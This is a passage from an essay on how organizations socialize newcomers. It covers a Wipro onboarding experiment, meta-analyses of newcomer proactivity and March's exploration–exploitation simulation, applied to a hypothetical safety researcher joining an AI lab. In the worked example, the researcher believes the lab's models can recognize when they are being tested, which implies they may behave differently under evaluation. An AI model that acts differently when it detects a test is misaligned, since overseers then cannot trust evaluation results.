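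She expected newcomers to do best when they experienced both, but in her second study only investiture made them feel more included. Feeling included predicted higher job satisfaction and stronger ties to the job. This fits the first half of Jones's argument, that affirmed newcomers are more content. Testing the second half, that contentment makes them leave the role as it is, would require measuring what they changed.

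### One hour at a call center

Wipro, an Indian company, runs call centers that answer questions from other firms' customers. For *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (2013), Cable, Gino and Staats changed one hour of the first day there for some recruits who joined between November 2010 and January 2011. The researchers decided which recruits got which version of that hour.

In one version, a senior manager spent 15 minutes explaining how the job would let recruits express themselves. The recruits then worked alone on an exercise about surviving on a life raft, and wrote about what made them unique, when they had been at their best and how they could repeat that in this job. Finally, they used their answers to introduce themselves to their future work group.

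In the other version, a senior manager and a star employee talked about Wipro's values and why it was an outstanding company. The recruits wrote about what made them proud to join it and discussed their answers. Both groups also got two fleece sweatshirts and a badge, with the recruit's own name on them in the first version and the company's name in the second. A third group had only the usual introduction, which focused on skills.

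| First day | Recruits | Share who left, relative to the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Own strengths | 96 | 1.00 |
| Pride in the company | 101 | 1.27 |
| Usual training | 408 | 1.47 |

The researchers counted departures until the end of May 2011. If the groups had been the same size, then for every 30 recruits who left after talking about their own strengths, about 38 would have left after hearing about the company and 44 after the usual training. That is a large difference for an intervention consisting of a one-hour session and sweatshirts, in an industry that commonly loses more than half its staff each year.

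The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. After adjusting for age, sex, experience, location and which client's customers the recruit served, Cable and colleagues found that the odds of leaving were 3.5 times as high in the company-pride group as in the own-strengths group. Without those adjustments, the odds would be only about 1.7 times as high, even if half of the own-strengths group had left. Much of the 3.5 figure must therefore come from the adjustments, which were based on only four clients and three locations. The adjusted odds for the usual-training group were about 2.6 times those for the own-strengths group. The company-pride and usual-training groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

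Recruits also joined and trained in batches of 15 to 25 people, and the researchers assigned whole batches to each version. The own-strengths group must have had only about five batches, so one popular trainer or one close group of friends could have affected its result. If batchmates' decisions to stay were even slightly alike, with a correlation of .05, 96 people in batches of 20 would provide about as much information as 49 people who decided independently.

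Customers' ratings are weaker evidence. Wipro supplied them for only one client. Agents from the own-strengths group scored significantly higher than those with the usual training, but not than those who had heard about the company. The paper's abstract reports higher customer satisfaction than in both groups, which is more than the results support.

The paper also includes a laboratory experiment with 175 students who joined a research team for a day or two. Those who wrote about their own strengths worked more accurately, were more likely to return the next day, and reported feeling freer to be themselves. Cable and colleagues used this last result to explain why the welcome worked.

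There is a serious problem with relying on the laboratory experiment. Harvard investigated one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, and concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies this. Her collaborators used a website, Many Co-Authors, to record who had handled the data for their joint papers. Both of her co-authors stated there that she was not involved in collecting the Wipro data but was involved in collecting the students' data, which neither of them had ever seen in raw form. Daniel Cable wrote on the site in 2023 that they still had the Wipro data and had reproduced the results, but that an agreement with the company prevented them from sharing the data.

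The Wipro result therefore doesn't depend on the findings from the students, though the explanation for it does. Recruits may have stayed because they felt able to be themselves, but introducing themselves to their work group may also have helped them make friends. Recruits who spent that time discussing Wipro had less chance to do so.

Neither explanation involves dissent. Recruits may stay because they like the job or need the money, and they may please callers by following the script very well. Cable and colleagues acknowledge that measuring role innovation would have been useful, and suggest that later studies look at new ideas, willingness to take risks and how people behave in meetings. An agent who told a supervisor that the script misled customers would have shown up in Wipro's figures only if she later quit or her callers noticed.

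The company-pride version was not divestiture in Van Maanen and Schein's sense either, though Kuang describes the comparison that way. Nobody asked those recruits to give anything up. The experiment compares two friendly welcomes, so it can't show what would happen to newcomers whose employer wanted them to change.

Even the recruits who talked about their own strengths had only part of their identity affirmed. They answered questions about their "best selves", the qualities they showed when at their best. But Indian call centers often expect staff to adopt a Western accent and attitude, and Wipro's recruits went on to two weeks of voice training, where they learned to change how they sounded.

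### Which parts of an academic a lab keeps

A lab can also affirm one part of Ruth's identity while restricting another. It probably wants her knowledge of how models behave under testing, her habit of doubting results and her reputation among other researchers. It has a harder time accepting her freedom to publish and to criticize the company.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It does publish safety research, so a critic like Ruth might agree with the rule and could still publish most work in her own field.

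Other restrictions protect the company. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months and had added more layers of review. Current and former researchers told the newspaper the company had become more reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. An academic who got used to that would be giving up a principle close to the center of the profession, that researchers should publish unwelcome results like any others.

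Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, described the same tension when he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable for a company, and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working there every day. Brundage had been at OpenAI for six years, so his account is about how people change over time as members and offers little evidence about a newcomer's first months.

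Some AI labs have used agreements that restricted what employees could say after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises. He wrote that the promises conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic would not enforce them.

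An agreement like OpenAI's old one is closer to divestiture than anything at Wipro, because it takes away a person's freedom to criticize the company publicly. But staff received it when they left, so it couldn't have shaped their first months unless they had heard about it earlier.

A newcomer can also criticize the organization publicly as she joins it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on the risk that AI systems will seek power, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that companies like Anthropic were building a technology with a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. Anthropic hired him anyway, which suggests that holding such a view doesn't disqualify a person. We can't infer from his hiring how often he will argue for slowing down, or whether he will still hold the view in three years.

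Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organization and in society. That could describe someone slowly compromising on their values, though he didn't blame onboarding for it.

These accounts come from people who felt strongly enough to write publicly, most of them as they were leaving. A researcher who gradually stopped caring about publication would have no reason to announce it, so nobody can use these accounts to estimate how common either experience is.

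Ordinary confidentiality may change people more than any of this, because it affects whom they talk to. Cable and colleagues cite an argument by Herminia Ibarra, who studies career changes, that new relationships help people revise their identities while old ones tie them to who they were. Marine training deliberately cuts recruits off from their friends. Ruth could keep her friends, but she couldn't answer when a former colleague at the university asked whether the lab's newest model could tell when it was being tested.

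She could still say in public that the labs move too fast, but she would have to leave out her best evidence. After a year, she might be able to discuss her work properly only with the people who train the models. Even if they were warm and respectful about her past and agreed with everything in her earlier papers, her old identity would weaken somewhat, because she would need it in fewer conversations.

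### Being welcomed as the critic

Suppose the lab encourages Ruth. On her first day, the head of the training team introduces her as the person who thinks they are all going too fast and tells everyone to listen to her. People ask for her objections and joke about her pessimism with obvious affection.

This welcome could make her more committed to the company than a cold one would. Cable and colleagues theorize that people who feel they are acting authentically attribute their behavior to themselves, and so become more committed to what they are doing. They add that people want others to see them as they see themselves, and withdraw from relationships in which they feel misunderstood. Ruth sees herself as a critic and her colleagues do too, so she might find it hard to leave, even if the release dates never moved.

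Her objections could also start to reassure people. An engineer with private doubts may feel that Ruth has already raised them, and managers can point to her as proof that the company listens. Ruth could then object every week without giving anyone a reason to change course. She would also have something to lose if she concluded that the lab should stop building larger models altogether, because she would be arguing against the existence of the place that values her objections.

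One reply is that a critic has to stay to object from the inside. If affirmation keeps Ruth at the lab for three years instead of one, she has more time to learn how managers make decisions and to raise concerns with them at the right moment. A researcher who feels she must hide her opinions may leave early or go quiet, and then the lab hears nothing from her. Cable and colleagues also cite research that links hiding one's identity to emotional exhaustion, and an exhausted person is unlikely to challenge the lab's strategy.

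The welcome might commit Ruth to her criticism as well as to the company. Once everyone knows her as the person who worries about the pace, she would lose some of her reputation by agreeing with a fast release. She could then become too stubborn to notice when the lab has good reasons to go ahead.

The Wipro experiment supports only one step of the argument, that affirmation makes people more likely to stay. We don't know whether it also makes them easier to satisfy. Call-center recruits' pride in being patient or funny didn't conflict with the company's plans, so even a perfect version of the experiment would be a poor guide to someone like Ruth.

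The reply is more convincing if the lab affirms Ruth's judgment than if it affirms her role as the resident pessimist. If managers value her judgment, they tell her what they decided about each of her warnings and why, and she can change her mind in either direction without disappointing anyone. If they value the role, they enjoy having a pessimist around. She could probably find out which they value by asking them to name a decision they made differently because of something she said.

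## What newcomers do for themselves

Newcomers don't just wait for an organization to bring them in. Ruth can decide whom to question, whom to have lunch with and how to think about a disappointment. Researchers call this proactivity, and Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller (2000), in *Predictors and Outcomes of Proactivity in the Socialization Process*, describe five forms of it:

- Information seeking is finding out about the job and the organization by asking people, reading documents or watching what others do.
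- Feedback seeking is asking how well one is doing.
- Relationship building is starting social contact with people at work.
- Positive framing is deliberately seeing a situation in a good light, for example as an opportunity and not a threat.
- Job change negotiation is trying to alter what the job requires so that it suits the newcomer better.

Ruth could do all five in a week. She asks which tests the lab runs before a release, and later whether her first report was any good. She joins the engineers for lunch. When the release date doesn't move, she tells herself that at least she now knows how the lab makes such decisions. Then she asks her manager if she can spend less time running tests and more time designing them.

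### Which behaviors go with settling in

Bauer and colleagues found that newcomers who did more of these things generally settled in better, though the correlations varied a lot.

| Behavior | Social acceptance | Role clarity | People in the acceptance studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | .25 | .23 | 7,092 |
| Feedback seeking | .32 | .21 | 3,966 |
| Relationship building | .31 | .20 | 1,892 |
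| Positive framing | .49 | .46 | 517 |
| Job change negotiation | .18 | .09 (not significant) | 3,868 |

Information seeking also correlated .19 with task mastery, and positive framing correlated .39. Positive framing therefore seems to be the most useful thing a newcomer can do, but the evidence for it comes from only three samples. Its correlation with role clarity has a 95 percent range of .11 to .71. That correlation was .60 in more collectivist and hierarchical countries and .13 in more individualistic ones, but with only three samples, at least one of those figures must come from a single sample. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a newcomer whose colleagues like her has more to be positive about.

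The figures for information seeking come from far more people, but they shrank when Bauer and colleagues also controlled for personality, onboarding tactics and support from mentors. Information seeking then had no significant link with role clarity or task mastery, and only a small one with social acceptance. People who ask many questions may understand their jobs better mainly because they are generally energetic or have helpful mentors.

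An earlier meta-analysis, *The effects of newcomer proactive behaviours on socialization outcomes* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), found a similar ranking across 45 samples with 11,508 people. It used relative weight analysis, which estimates how much each behavior contributes to predicting an outcome when the behaviors overlap. Positive framing was the strongest predictor of five of the seven outcomes. Relationship building was the strongest predictor of social integration, although positive framing had the higher simple correlation with it in Bauer and colleagues' analysis. Job change negotiation was the weakest predictor overall.

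But negotiation is also the only one of the five behaviors aimed at changing the job. Zhao and colleagues' seven outcomes all concern how well newcomers settle in, perform and stay, so a behavior that changed the job without improving any of these would rank last. Negotiation might well rank first in a study that counted changes to the job. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller left negotiation out of their own study because newcomers so seldom do it.

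On average, newcomers who negotiated don't seem to have been less accepted by their colleagues. The correlation between negotiation and social acceptance was about .08 in more individualistic countries and .38 in more collectivist ones. However, Yin, Liden and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Are Newcomer Proactive Behaviors Received by Leaders and Peers?* that colleagues don't always welcome a newcomer's initiative. Asking for different duties is also milder than asking a company to slow down.

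### Feeling in control

Ashford and Black (1996), in *Proactivity During Organizational Entry*, studied how MBA graduates try to feel in control of a new job. Those with a stronger desire for control did more to adapt to the job, seeking more information, socializing more and framing things more positively, and they also negotiated more changes to it.

Wanting control doesn't seem to be enough to change one's job, though. Stewart Black and Susan Ashford (1995) tested Nicholson's theory on new hires and linked wanting control to changing oneself but not to changing the job. Perhaps people who want control ask for changes and their managers refuse, or they ask only for small ones. They may also feel more in control just by learning to predict what will happen. Ruth would feel less helpless once she knew which meeting decides a release date, even if nobody invited her to it.

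Positive framing is the clearest case of a newcomer changing herself, because it leaves the situation as it was. If Ruth treats each release date that stays fixed as a lesson in how the company works, she will probably be happier and get along better with her colleagues. She may also stop minding that the dates never move. But a researcher who sees an ignored warning as practice for a better one may stay long enough to give the better one.

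A newcomer can be proactive without being independent. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller present proactivity as a way of becoming a fully adjusted insider, and they quote a definition of socialization in which the newcomer "generally accepts the established ways" of the organization. Someone who asks 20 questions a day may simply learn those ways sooner. *Sculptures or Sculptors?*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, found that organizations' tactics affected how newcomers settled in more than the newcomers' own efforts did, although those efforts mattered relatively more in recent studies.

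### Whom to ask

Anyone on the training team can tell Ruth where the lab keeps its test records. But if she asks whether a bad result is serious enough to delay a release, the answer takes judgment, and engineers who have worked together for years may all judge it the same way.

Suppose she asks *n* engineers who are equally reliable but tend to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of *r* between their errors. Together their answers are worth this many independent ones:

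`n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)`

With a correlation of .80 between their errors, five engineers are worth about 1.2 independent judges. Ten are worth hardly any more, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.25. Adding one equally reliable person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a full judge. Ruth is unlikely to notice the difference, though, because ten people who agree are very convincing.

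Feedback depends even more on who gives it, because that person also sets the standard. An engineer might call Ruth's report excellent because it was short and didn't delay a training run, while a safety researcher might call the same report thin. If Ruth asks only engineers how she is doing, she will learn to write reports that engineers like.

Ruth's confidence could affect how much she asks. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller cite a study in which newcomers who doubted their abilities sought more information when they had access to colleagues and their work depended closely on other people's. Ruth would be less sure of herself on the training team and would need the engineers' help, so she would probably ask them many questions. She could ask other newcomers or a mentor elsewhere in the lab some of these, but the engineers would be easier to ask because they would be sitting next to her.

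A newcomer who mainly wants to be heard still has reason to talk to teammates. A field survey in *Newcomers Building Social Capital by Proactive Networking* found that newcomers who networked more had more colleagues they could go to for advice, and those with more such colleagues had a better reputation among managers. The engineers who persuade Ruth that a bad result is normal may also help get her next warning taken seriously.

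### When a team takes a newcomer's advice

In an experiment published in 2004, Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine tested whether teams would adopt a newcomer's strategy. Each team had a commander and two subordinates, who monitored planes flying through a simulated airspace. Some teams chose their own strategy, and the researchers assigned one to the rest. After a work shift, the researchers told each team that it had succeeded or failed. They then replaced one subordinate with a confederate, who suggested a new strategy for the next shift.

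The newcomers had more influence on teams that had failed than on teams that had succeeded, and more when the researchers had assigned the old strategy than when the team had chosen it. These results make sense if success gives people no reason to risk a change and if people dislike admitting that they chose badly. The newcomer played the same part in every team, so the differences came from what had happened before the newcomer arrived.

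A team's expectations matter as well as its results. Thomas Hansen, in a thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, used the same kind of task and varied how optimistic teams were about their final shift. More optimistic teams were less receptive to the newcomer's suggestion. Assertive newcomers had more success than unassertive ones. That is mildly encouraging for people who are willing to criticize a company when they interview there.

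Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, write that groups also tend to learn from newcomers when an idea's merits are easy to see. But they cite a review of 50 years of research which concluded that groups use newcomers' knowledge fairly rarely. Kane and Rink suggest that groups want to know whether a newcomer is one of them before they consider what she knows.

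In one of their experiments, 118 American students imagined belonging to a project group at a medical device company. A newcomer told the group either that "we" should do things another way or that "you" should. Students were more accepting of permanent newcomers who said "we", and more willing to use the ideas of permanent newcomers they accepted. For temporary newcomers, the wording made no such difference, and students' willingness to use their ideas didn't depend on accepting them.

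The participants were students reading a scenario, though a second experiment with real groups pointed the same way. If the result holds at a lab, Ruth could speak more bluntly as a fellow on a fixed term than as a permanent member of the training team. As a permanent member she would do better to say "we", and after a year of saying it she might come to see herself as part of the team.

A newcomer can be at a disadvantage even in a group that formed minutes earlier. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes a 2026 experiment by Sydney Phlegar and colleagues with 370 online teams. Two strangers chatted for five minutes about what makes a good airline pilot, while a third watched a nature video. All three then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot job. Everyone received notes that made the best applicant look like the worst, but one person also had information that showed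 otherwise.

Teams chose correctly 28.7 percent of the time when one of the original pair held that information and 15 percent when the newcomer did. Picking at random would have been right 25 percent of the time, so even the original members had only modest success. The researchers also told teams that some members had scored highly on a test of insight into people, but the test was fake. Teams chose correctly 23.5 percent of the time when a supposed high scorer held the information and 16 percent when a low scorer did, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, an email telling the engineers that Ruth's research is distinguished might not help her much.

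### Newcomers who do change a group

*Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process* (Hayashi, 2023) reports two experiments with 231 psychology students. A member with a different view changed the majority's view more by arriving as a newcomer than by being there from the start. The experiments used conversational agents (programs that take part in a discussion), which may state a new view more clearly than a person who has only just realized that she knows something the others don't.

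A newcomer can also improve a group's decisions without persuading it of anything. Kellogg School of Management (2009) describes a study in which a newcomer joined each group about five minutes into a discussion. Groups were more likely to solve the problem when the newcomer was a social outsider. The outsiders' presence changed how the existing members dealt with one another, though the outsiders did not necessarily know anything new, ask harder questions or hold out for a different view. These groups were less confident and thought they had worked together less well. If Ruth had this effect on the training team, the engineers might make better decisions but feel that their meetings had got worse.

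New members can also make existing members more creative. Choi (2005) reported that groups whose membership changed between tasks produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than groups whose membership stayed the same. Existing members became more creative when the newcomer produced many ideas. However, producing ideas is easier than giving up a strategy, because nobody has to abandon what they already do.

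Authority helps a newcomer change a team's strategy. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *New boss?* describes a study in which 44 student teams ran a simulated food truck, and half of them got a new leader from another team partway through. The teams with new leaders made bigger changes to their strategy. Choi and Levine's newcomer, however, was a subordinate, as Ruth would be.

How a team disagrees may also matter. Toronto Metropolitan University summarizes a 2025 study by Montani, Dufour and Andiappan in which newcomers who trusted their coworkers were more innovative. The effect was strongest in teams that disagreed a lot about the work but had little personal friction.

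### A safety hire on a successful team

Suppose the training team's last model beat its competitors and came out on time, and the engineers expect the next one to do even better. Choi and Levine's result and Hansen's both suggest that the engineers would not be very receptive to a newcomer who wanted to change their approach. Ruth's worrying test result may not make them more receptive. If the team judges its work by how capable its models are and whether they are ready on time, it can still consider a model a success when it behaves badly in a safety test.

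She would probably have more success proposing a new test. If it catches a fault that the old one missed, the engineers can easily see its merits and adopt it without giving up a plan they believe in. After a year she might have changed several of the team's methods but none of its release dates. She might also feel, with some reason, that the team listens to her.

Asking the team to slow down is harder than anything Choi and Levine's newcomers attempted, because Ruth would be questioning the team's goal, while they proposed a different way to reach a goal everyone shared. But she has more time than they had, and a team that is succeeding now will eventually have a failure. The team may be most willing to listen to her about the schedule just after a release has gone badly.

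It also matters who chose the schedule. If the company's leaders set the release dates, the engineers are more like the teams that worked to an assigned strategy, and some of them might readily agree with Ruth that the dates are too early. But only the leaders could change the dates, and they don't sit near Ruth.

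## What an organization loses when newcomers conform quickly

If the engineers win Ruth over in her first few months, she will get on better with them and meetings will be shorter. But she may have been right about something, and the lab can't learn it from her once she has stopped believing it. James March, an organizational theorist at Stanford, simulated this kind of loss on a computer in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991).

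March distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organization already knows. Organizations need both, but exploitation tends to crowd out exploration because its rewards are surer and come sooner. A company that improves a product it already sells may see results within months, while its basic research may produce nothing for years. Newcomers can help an organization explore, but only while they still disagree with it.

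### How the simulation works

March's simulation has 30 questions, each with a right answer of yes or no that the computer picks at random. It also has 50 people, and each is equally likely to start with a yes, a no or no opinion on any question. On average, a person therefore starts out right on a third of the questions and wrong on another third.

The organization has its own official answers, which March calls the organizational code. In a real company they would be found in its rules, procedures and norms. The code starts with no opinion on anything. In each round, two kinds of learning take place:

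- People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an answer that differs from a person's own, that person switches to the code's answer with probability p1, the socialization rate.
- The code learns from people, but only from those who are right about more questions than it is. If most of this group disagree with the code on a question, it switches to their answer with probability `1 − (1 − p2)^k`. Here p2 is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who don't.

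If p2 is .50, a single accurate dissenter has a 50 percent chance of changing the code in a given round. Two who agree with each other have a 75 percent chance, and three have about 88 percent.

People in the simulation never check an answer against the world or learn directly from a colleague. The rounds go on until the code and all 50 people give the same answers. After that the answers can't change, even if some are wrong. March ran each combination of settings 80 times and looked at how many of the final answers were right.

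The socialization rate is how fast people adopt the organization's beliefs, whatever the method, so a persuasive engineer at the next desk could produce a higher rate than a month of structured classes.

### One round at Ruth's lab

A smaller version is easy to work through by hand. Suppose there are four questions and three people, and the right answer to every question is yes.

| Question | Lab's code | Ruth | First engineer | Second engineer |
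|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do longer tests find more faults? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do faults in small models also appear in large ones? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the models recognize the tests? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Do outside testers find faults that staff miss? | No opinion | No | No opinion | No opinion |
| Number right | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ruth is the only person who is right about more questions than the code, so the code can change only by adopting her answers. She is also the only one who knows that the models can recognize the tests. The lab will find this out only if her answer becomes part of the code before she abandons it for the code's current answer.

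Let the code's learning rate be .50. The chances for that question after one round are:

| What happens | Fast socialization (p1 = .90) | Slow socialization (p1 = .10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth switches and the code doesn't | 45% | 5% |
| Both switch | 45% | 5% |
| The code switches and Ruth doesn't | 5% | 45% |
| Neither switches | 5% | 45% |

In the first row, the right answer is gone. Ruth now believes that the models can't recognize the tests, as everyone else does, and nobody can rediscover the truth because nobody looks at the world. In the second row, Ruth and the code trade answers. That sounds absurd, but the right answer survives in the code, and she will probably learn it back. If neither switches, they go through the same thing again in the next round. Over all the rounds, the chance of losing the right answer is:

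`p1 × (1 − p2) / (1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2))`

This is 47 percent with fast socialization and 9 percent with slow socialization. If a second person shared all of Ruth's beliefs, the figures would fall to 22 percent and about 1 percent, partly because two dissenters are more likely to change the code and partly because both would have to give in.

Fast socialization also does some good here. The second engineer is wrong about small models, and he has a 90 percent chance of learning the right answer in the first round, compared with 10 percent under slow socialization.

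Ruth can also mislead the lab. She is wrong about outside testers, but because she is the most accurate person there, her mistake has a 50 percent chance of entering the code in each round. The engineers, who had no opinion, would then learn the mistake from the code.

### Slow learners and new arrivals

In the full simulation, organizations ended up with more knowledge when their members learned slowly from the code. They did best by far when members learned slowly and the code adapted quickly. When members learned quickly, organizations did better if the code adapted slowly, probably because a code that adapts quickly picks up early mistakes that everyone then copies.

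March also mixed fast learners (p1 = .90) with slow ones (p1 = .10). A mixed organization ended up knowing more than one where everyone learned at the same average rate. The slow learners contributed more than their share of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit because they quickly adopted each correction once it entered the code. March points out that this gives nobody a reason to learn slowly. Ruth might spend a year as the awkward person on the team, only for the engineers to adopt what she was right about and do better work than she does.

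Hiring new people can make up for fast socialization. When March let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs, a moderate amount of turnover improved the code if socialization was fast. If socialization was slow, turnover made the code worse. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were occasionally right about something the code had wrong, while the code already contained most of what the people who left knew.

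Turnover mattered most when the right answers changed over time. March gave each one a 2 percent chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to hold the same answers, including the outdated ones. With 10 percent turnover per round, it stayed moderately accurate. Facts about AI models can also go out of date, since a new model may recognize a test that the last one didn't.

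But these newcomers had random beliefs, and March warned that recruits whose beliefs were already close to the code would be much less useful. A lab that hires people who share its outlook, as Schein said organizations tend to do, can therefore take on a lot of new staff without getting many new ideas.

*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) extended the simulation using March's original program. In a stable world, turnover of about 1 percent per round worked best. Above about 3 percent, March's main result reversed, and organizations with fast socialization knew more than those with slow socialization. Enough new people were arriving to keep the organization's beliefs varied without slow learners.

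It is hard to say which side of that line a real company is on, because a round has no fixed length. Turnover of 1 percent per round would be about 11 percent a year if a round lasted a month, and about 41 percent if it lasted a week. It is therefore unclear whether a lab that is hiring quickly has enough fresh opinions to lose little by training people fast.

Rodan also let people change their beliefs at random, as if they were trying things out. This helped most when they could do it on any question. When they could do it only on questions the code didn't yet answer, it made no noticeable difference under fast socialization, because the code soon answered nearly every question. A lab that invited Ruth to question only what it hadn't yet decided would be following the less useful policy.

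### Groups with a few links between them

March's simulated people learn only from the code, but Ruth would learn mostly from the engineers near her. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the code and had simulated people learn from one another. Each person started in a group of seven. In every round, each person had a 30 percent chance, on each question, of adopting the majority view among the contacts who were performing better than they were.

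The questions were also harder. There were 100 of them in bundles of five, and a bundle earned five points if a person got all five answers right and nothing otherwise, much as a machine may not run if one part is broken.

Fang and colleagues then replaced some of the links inside groups with random links between groups. The organization did best when they replaced about 10 percent of them. With more links between groups, people agreed sooner but on worse answers. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was only 36.7 out of 100, much lower than with fewer links, but it was close to zero when the groups had no contact at all.

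Complete isolation did so badly because most of what a group needs to know starts out in other groups. A person with random beliefs has a 1 in 243 chance of getting a whole bundle right. The chance that at least one person starts with a particular bundle right is about 3 percent in a group of seven, but about 68 percent among 280 people, the number in the paper's main text. Isolation preserves good ideas, but it also stops them from reaching other groups that could use them.

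Their published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), found that a moderate number of links still worked best when they varied the problem's difficulty, the rate of change in the world and turnover.

The result depends on how people choose whom to copy. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts* (Walker, 2018) reports Fang and colleagues' own caveat that if people copy only their single best contact, the effect of the groups becomes much weaker and tends to reverse, with very few or very many links working best. Engineers who all imitate the most admired person on their team might be closer to that case.

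Walker also built a version in which people learned from both their colleagues and a code. Loosely linked groups did better than tightly linked ones when there was no code or it changed only every ten rounds, but not when it changed every round. A company that constantly sends everyone its latest best practices may therefore lose some of the benefit of having separate groups.

These simulations give some support to the idea that a lab should have a separate safety group that stays in regular contact with the people who build models. But the simulated groups all work on the same problem and have the same goal, which may not be true of a safety group and a training team.

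### Trouble with the slow-learning result

Other researchers have had some difficulty reproducing March's simulation exactly. Mitomi, in *R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model*, notes that March never published the program and described it vaguely. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the simulation from March's article and later obtained his own program, which included steps that the article doesn't mention. Leaving those steps out changed the numbers only slightly. Slow learning also worked better in their version, which they ran 10,000 times instead of March's 80.

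Their more serious objection concerns people's initial beliefs. Chanda and colleagues replaced 15 percent of each person's beliefs with wrong ones, so people started out wrong on 43 percent of the questions and right on 28 percent, on average. The code's final accuracy fell from over 70 percent to under 40 percent, and organizations with mostly fast learners now did better than those with mostly slow learners. Their explanation is that the code takes in many of its members' errors, and everyone then learns those errors from the code.

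So the case for keeping dissenters depends on how often they are right. Ruth would say that the lab's critics are right often enough to be worth protecting. An engineer who thinks most worries about fast releases are mistaken could accept March's argument and still want her to conform quickly. The simulation can't show which of them is right, because the programmer decides in advance how many of people's beliefs are true.

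Very slow socialization causes a different problem. In *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, Mitomi and Takahashi (2015) tested both ends of the range of socialization rates, which March had left out. They found that knowledge was highest at a rate in between, because very slow learners often left the organization stuck. If Ruth learned nothing from the code, it would stop learning from her as soon as it was right about as many questions as she was. She has to learn some of what the lab knows to stay ahead of the code. They add that the best rate may be an ordinary one, so a normal company may already be close to it.

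Walker objects to judging organizations only by what they eventually know, because this ignores how long they took to learn it. Suppose one lab reaches 80 percent accuracy in a month and stays there, while another reaches 90 percent after two years. The second lab scores higher on March's measure, but it may have released several models during the period when it knew less than the first.

### Where a safety team doesn't fit

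Every belief in these simulations is either right or wrong, and so are some of Ruth's. For example, the lab could find out whether a model recognizes a test by comparing how it behaves in the test and in ordinary use. But her belief that the lab releases models too fast depends partly on facts that may take years to come out, and partly on how much risk a company should impose on other people. Two researchers who agreed about every test result could still disagree about the pace of releases, and the lab could not use a score to decide which of them to copy.

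The people who shape the code are also chosen for being more accurate than it is, although nobody in the simulation can see the right answers. A real lab would have to judge accuracy by reputation, and in her second month Ruth has hardly any reputation there. Rodan tried choosing these people by seniority instead, and when seniority was the only criterion, the organization couldn't learn at all. If a lab's decisions are made by people who rose by training successful models, their success may be weak evidence of how well they judge safety.

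Finally, nobody in the simulation has power over anyone else. People can disagree with the code without penalty, and they give up a belief only by sincerely adopting another. Ruth has a manager who evaluates her, so she may keep her belief but stop mentioning it. The lab then can't use the belief, just as if she had given it up, though it could still learn of it by asking her.

Power also affects which subjects an organization will learn about. March gave the code one learning rate for all 30 questions, but a lab's leaders might readily accept corrections to a test and hardly ever accept corrections to the release schedule. Suppose the code's learning rate is .50 for tests and .05 for the schedule, and Ruth is right about both. With slow socialization (p1 = .10), the lab has a 9 percent chance of losing what she knows about tests and a 66 percent chance of losing what she knows about the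 schedule. With fast socialization, the chance of losing what she knows about the schedule rises to 94 percent. Slow socialization therefore helps somewhat, but she would still probably come to agree with the lab about the schedule before it learned from her.

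## Fellowships, residencies and direct hiring at frontier labs

How quickly a lab could win Ruth over depends partly on how she joins. In 2025 and 2026, people entered safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind through fellowships, temporary research jobs and ordinary applications. The companies publish a fair amount about who can apply and how long each post lasts, but little about how colleagues treat newcomers.

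### Fellows who work outside the company

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. It planned to start with 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on safety research. The company said fellows would "not be officially employed by Anthropic". Each would have weekly research meetings with Anthropic mentors. They would work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, alongside safety researchers from other organizations, and Anthropic promised them regular chances to visit its own offices.

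The program has since grown, and fellowships are now shorter, at four months. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. This gives fellows a real choice, though mostly among questions that the lab's staff thought worth asking. They work mainly with models and tools that outsiders can also use, and aim for a public result such as a paper. Over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship.

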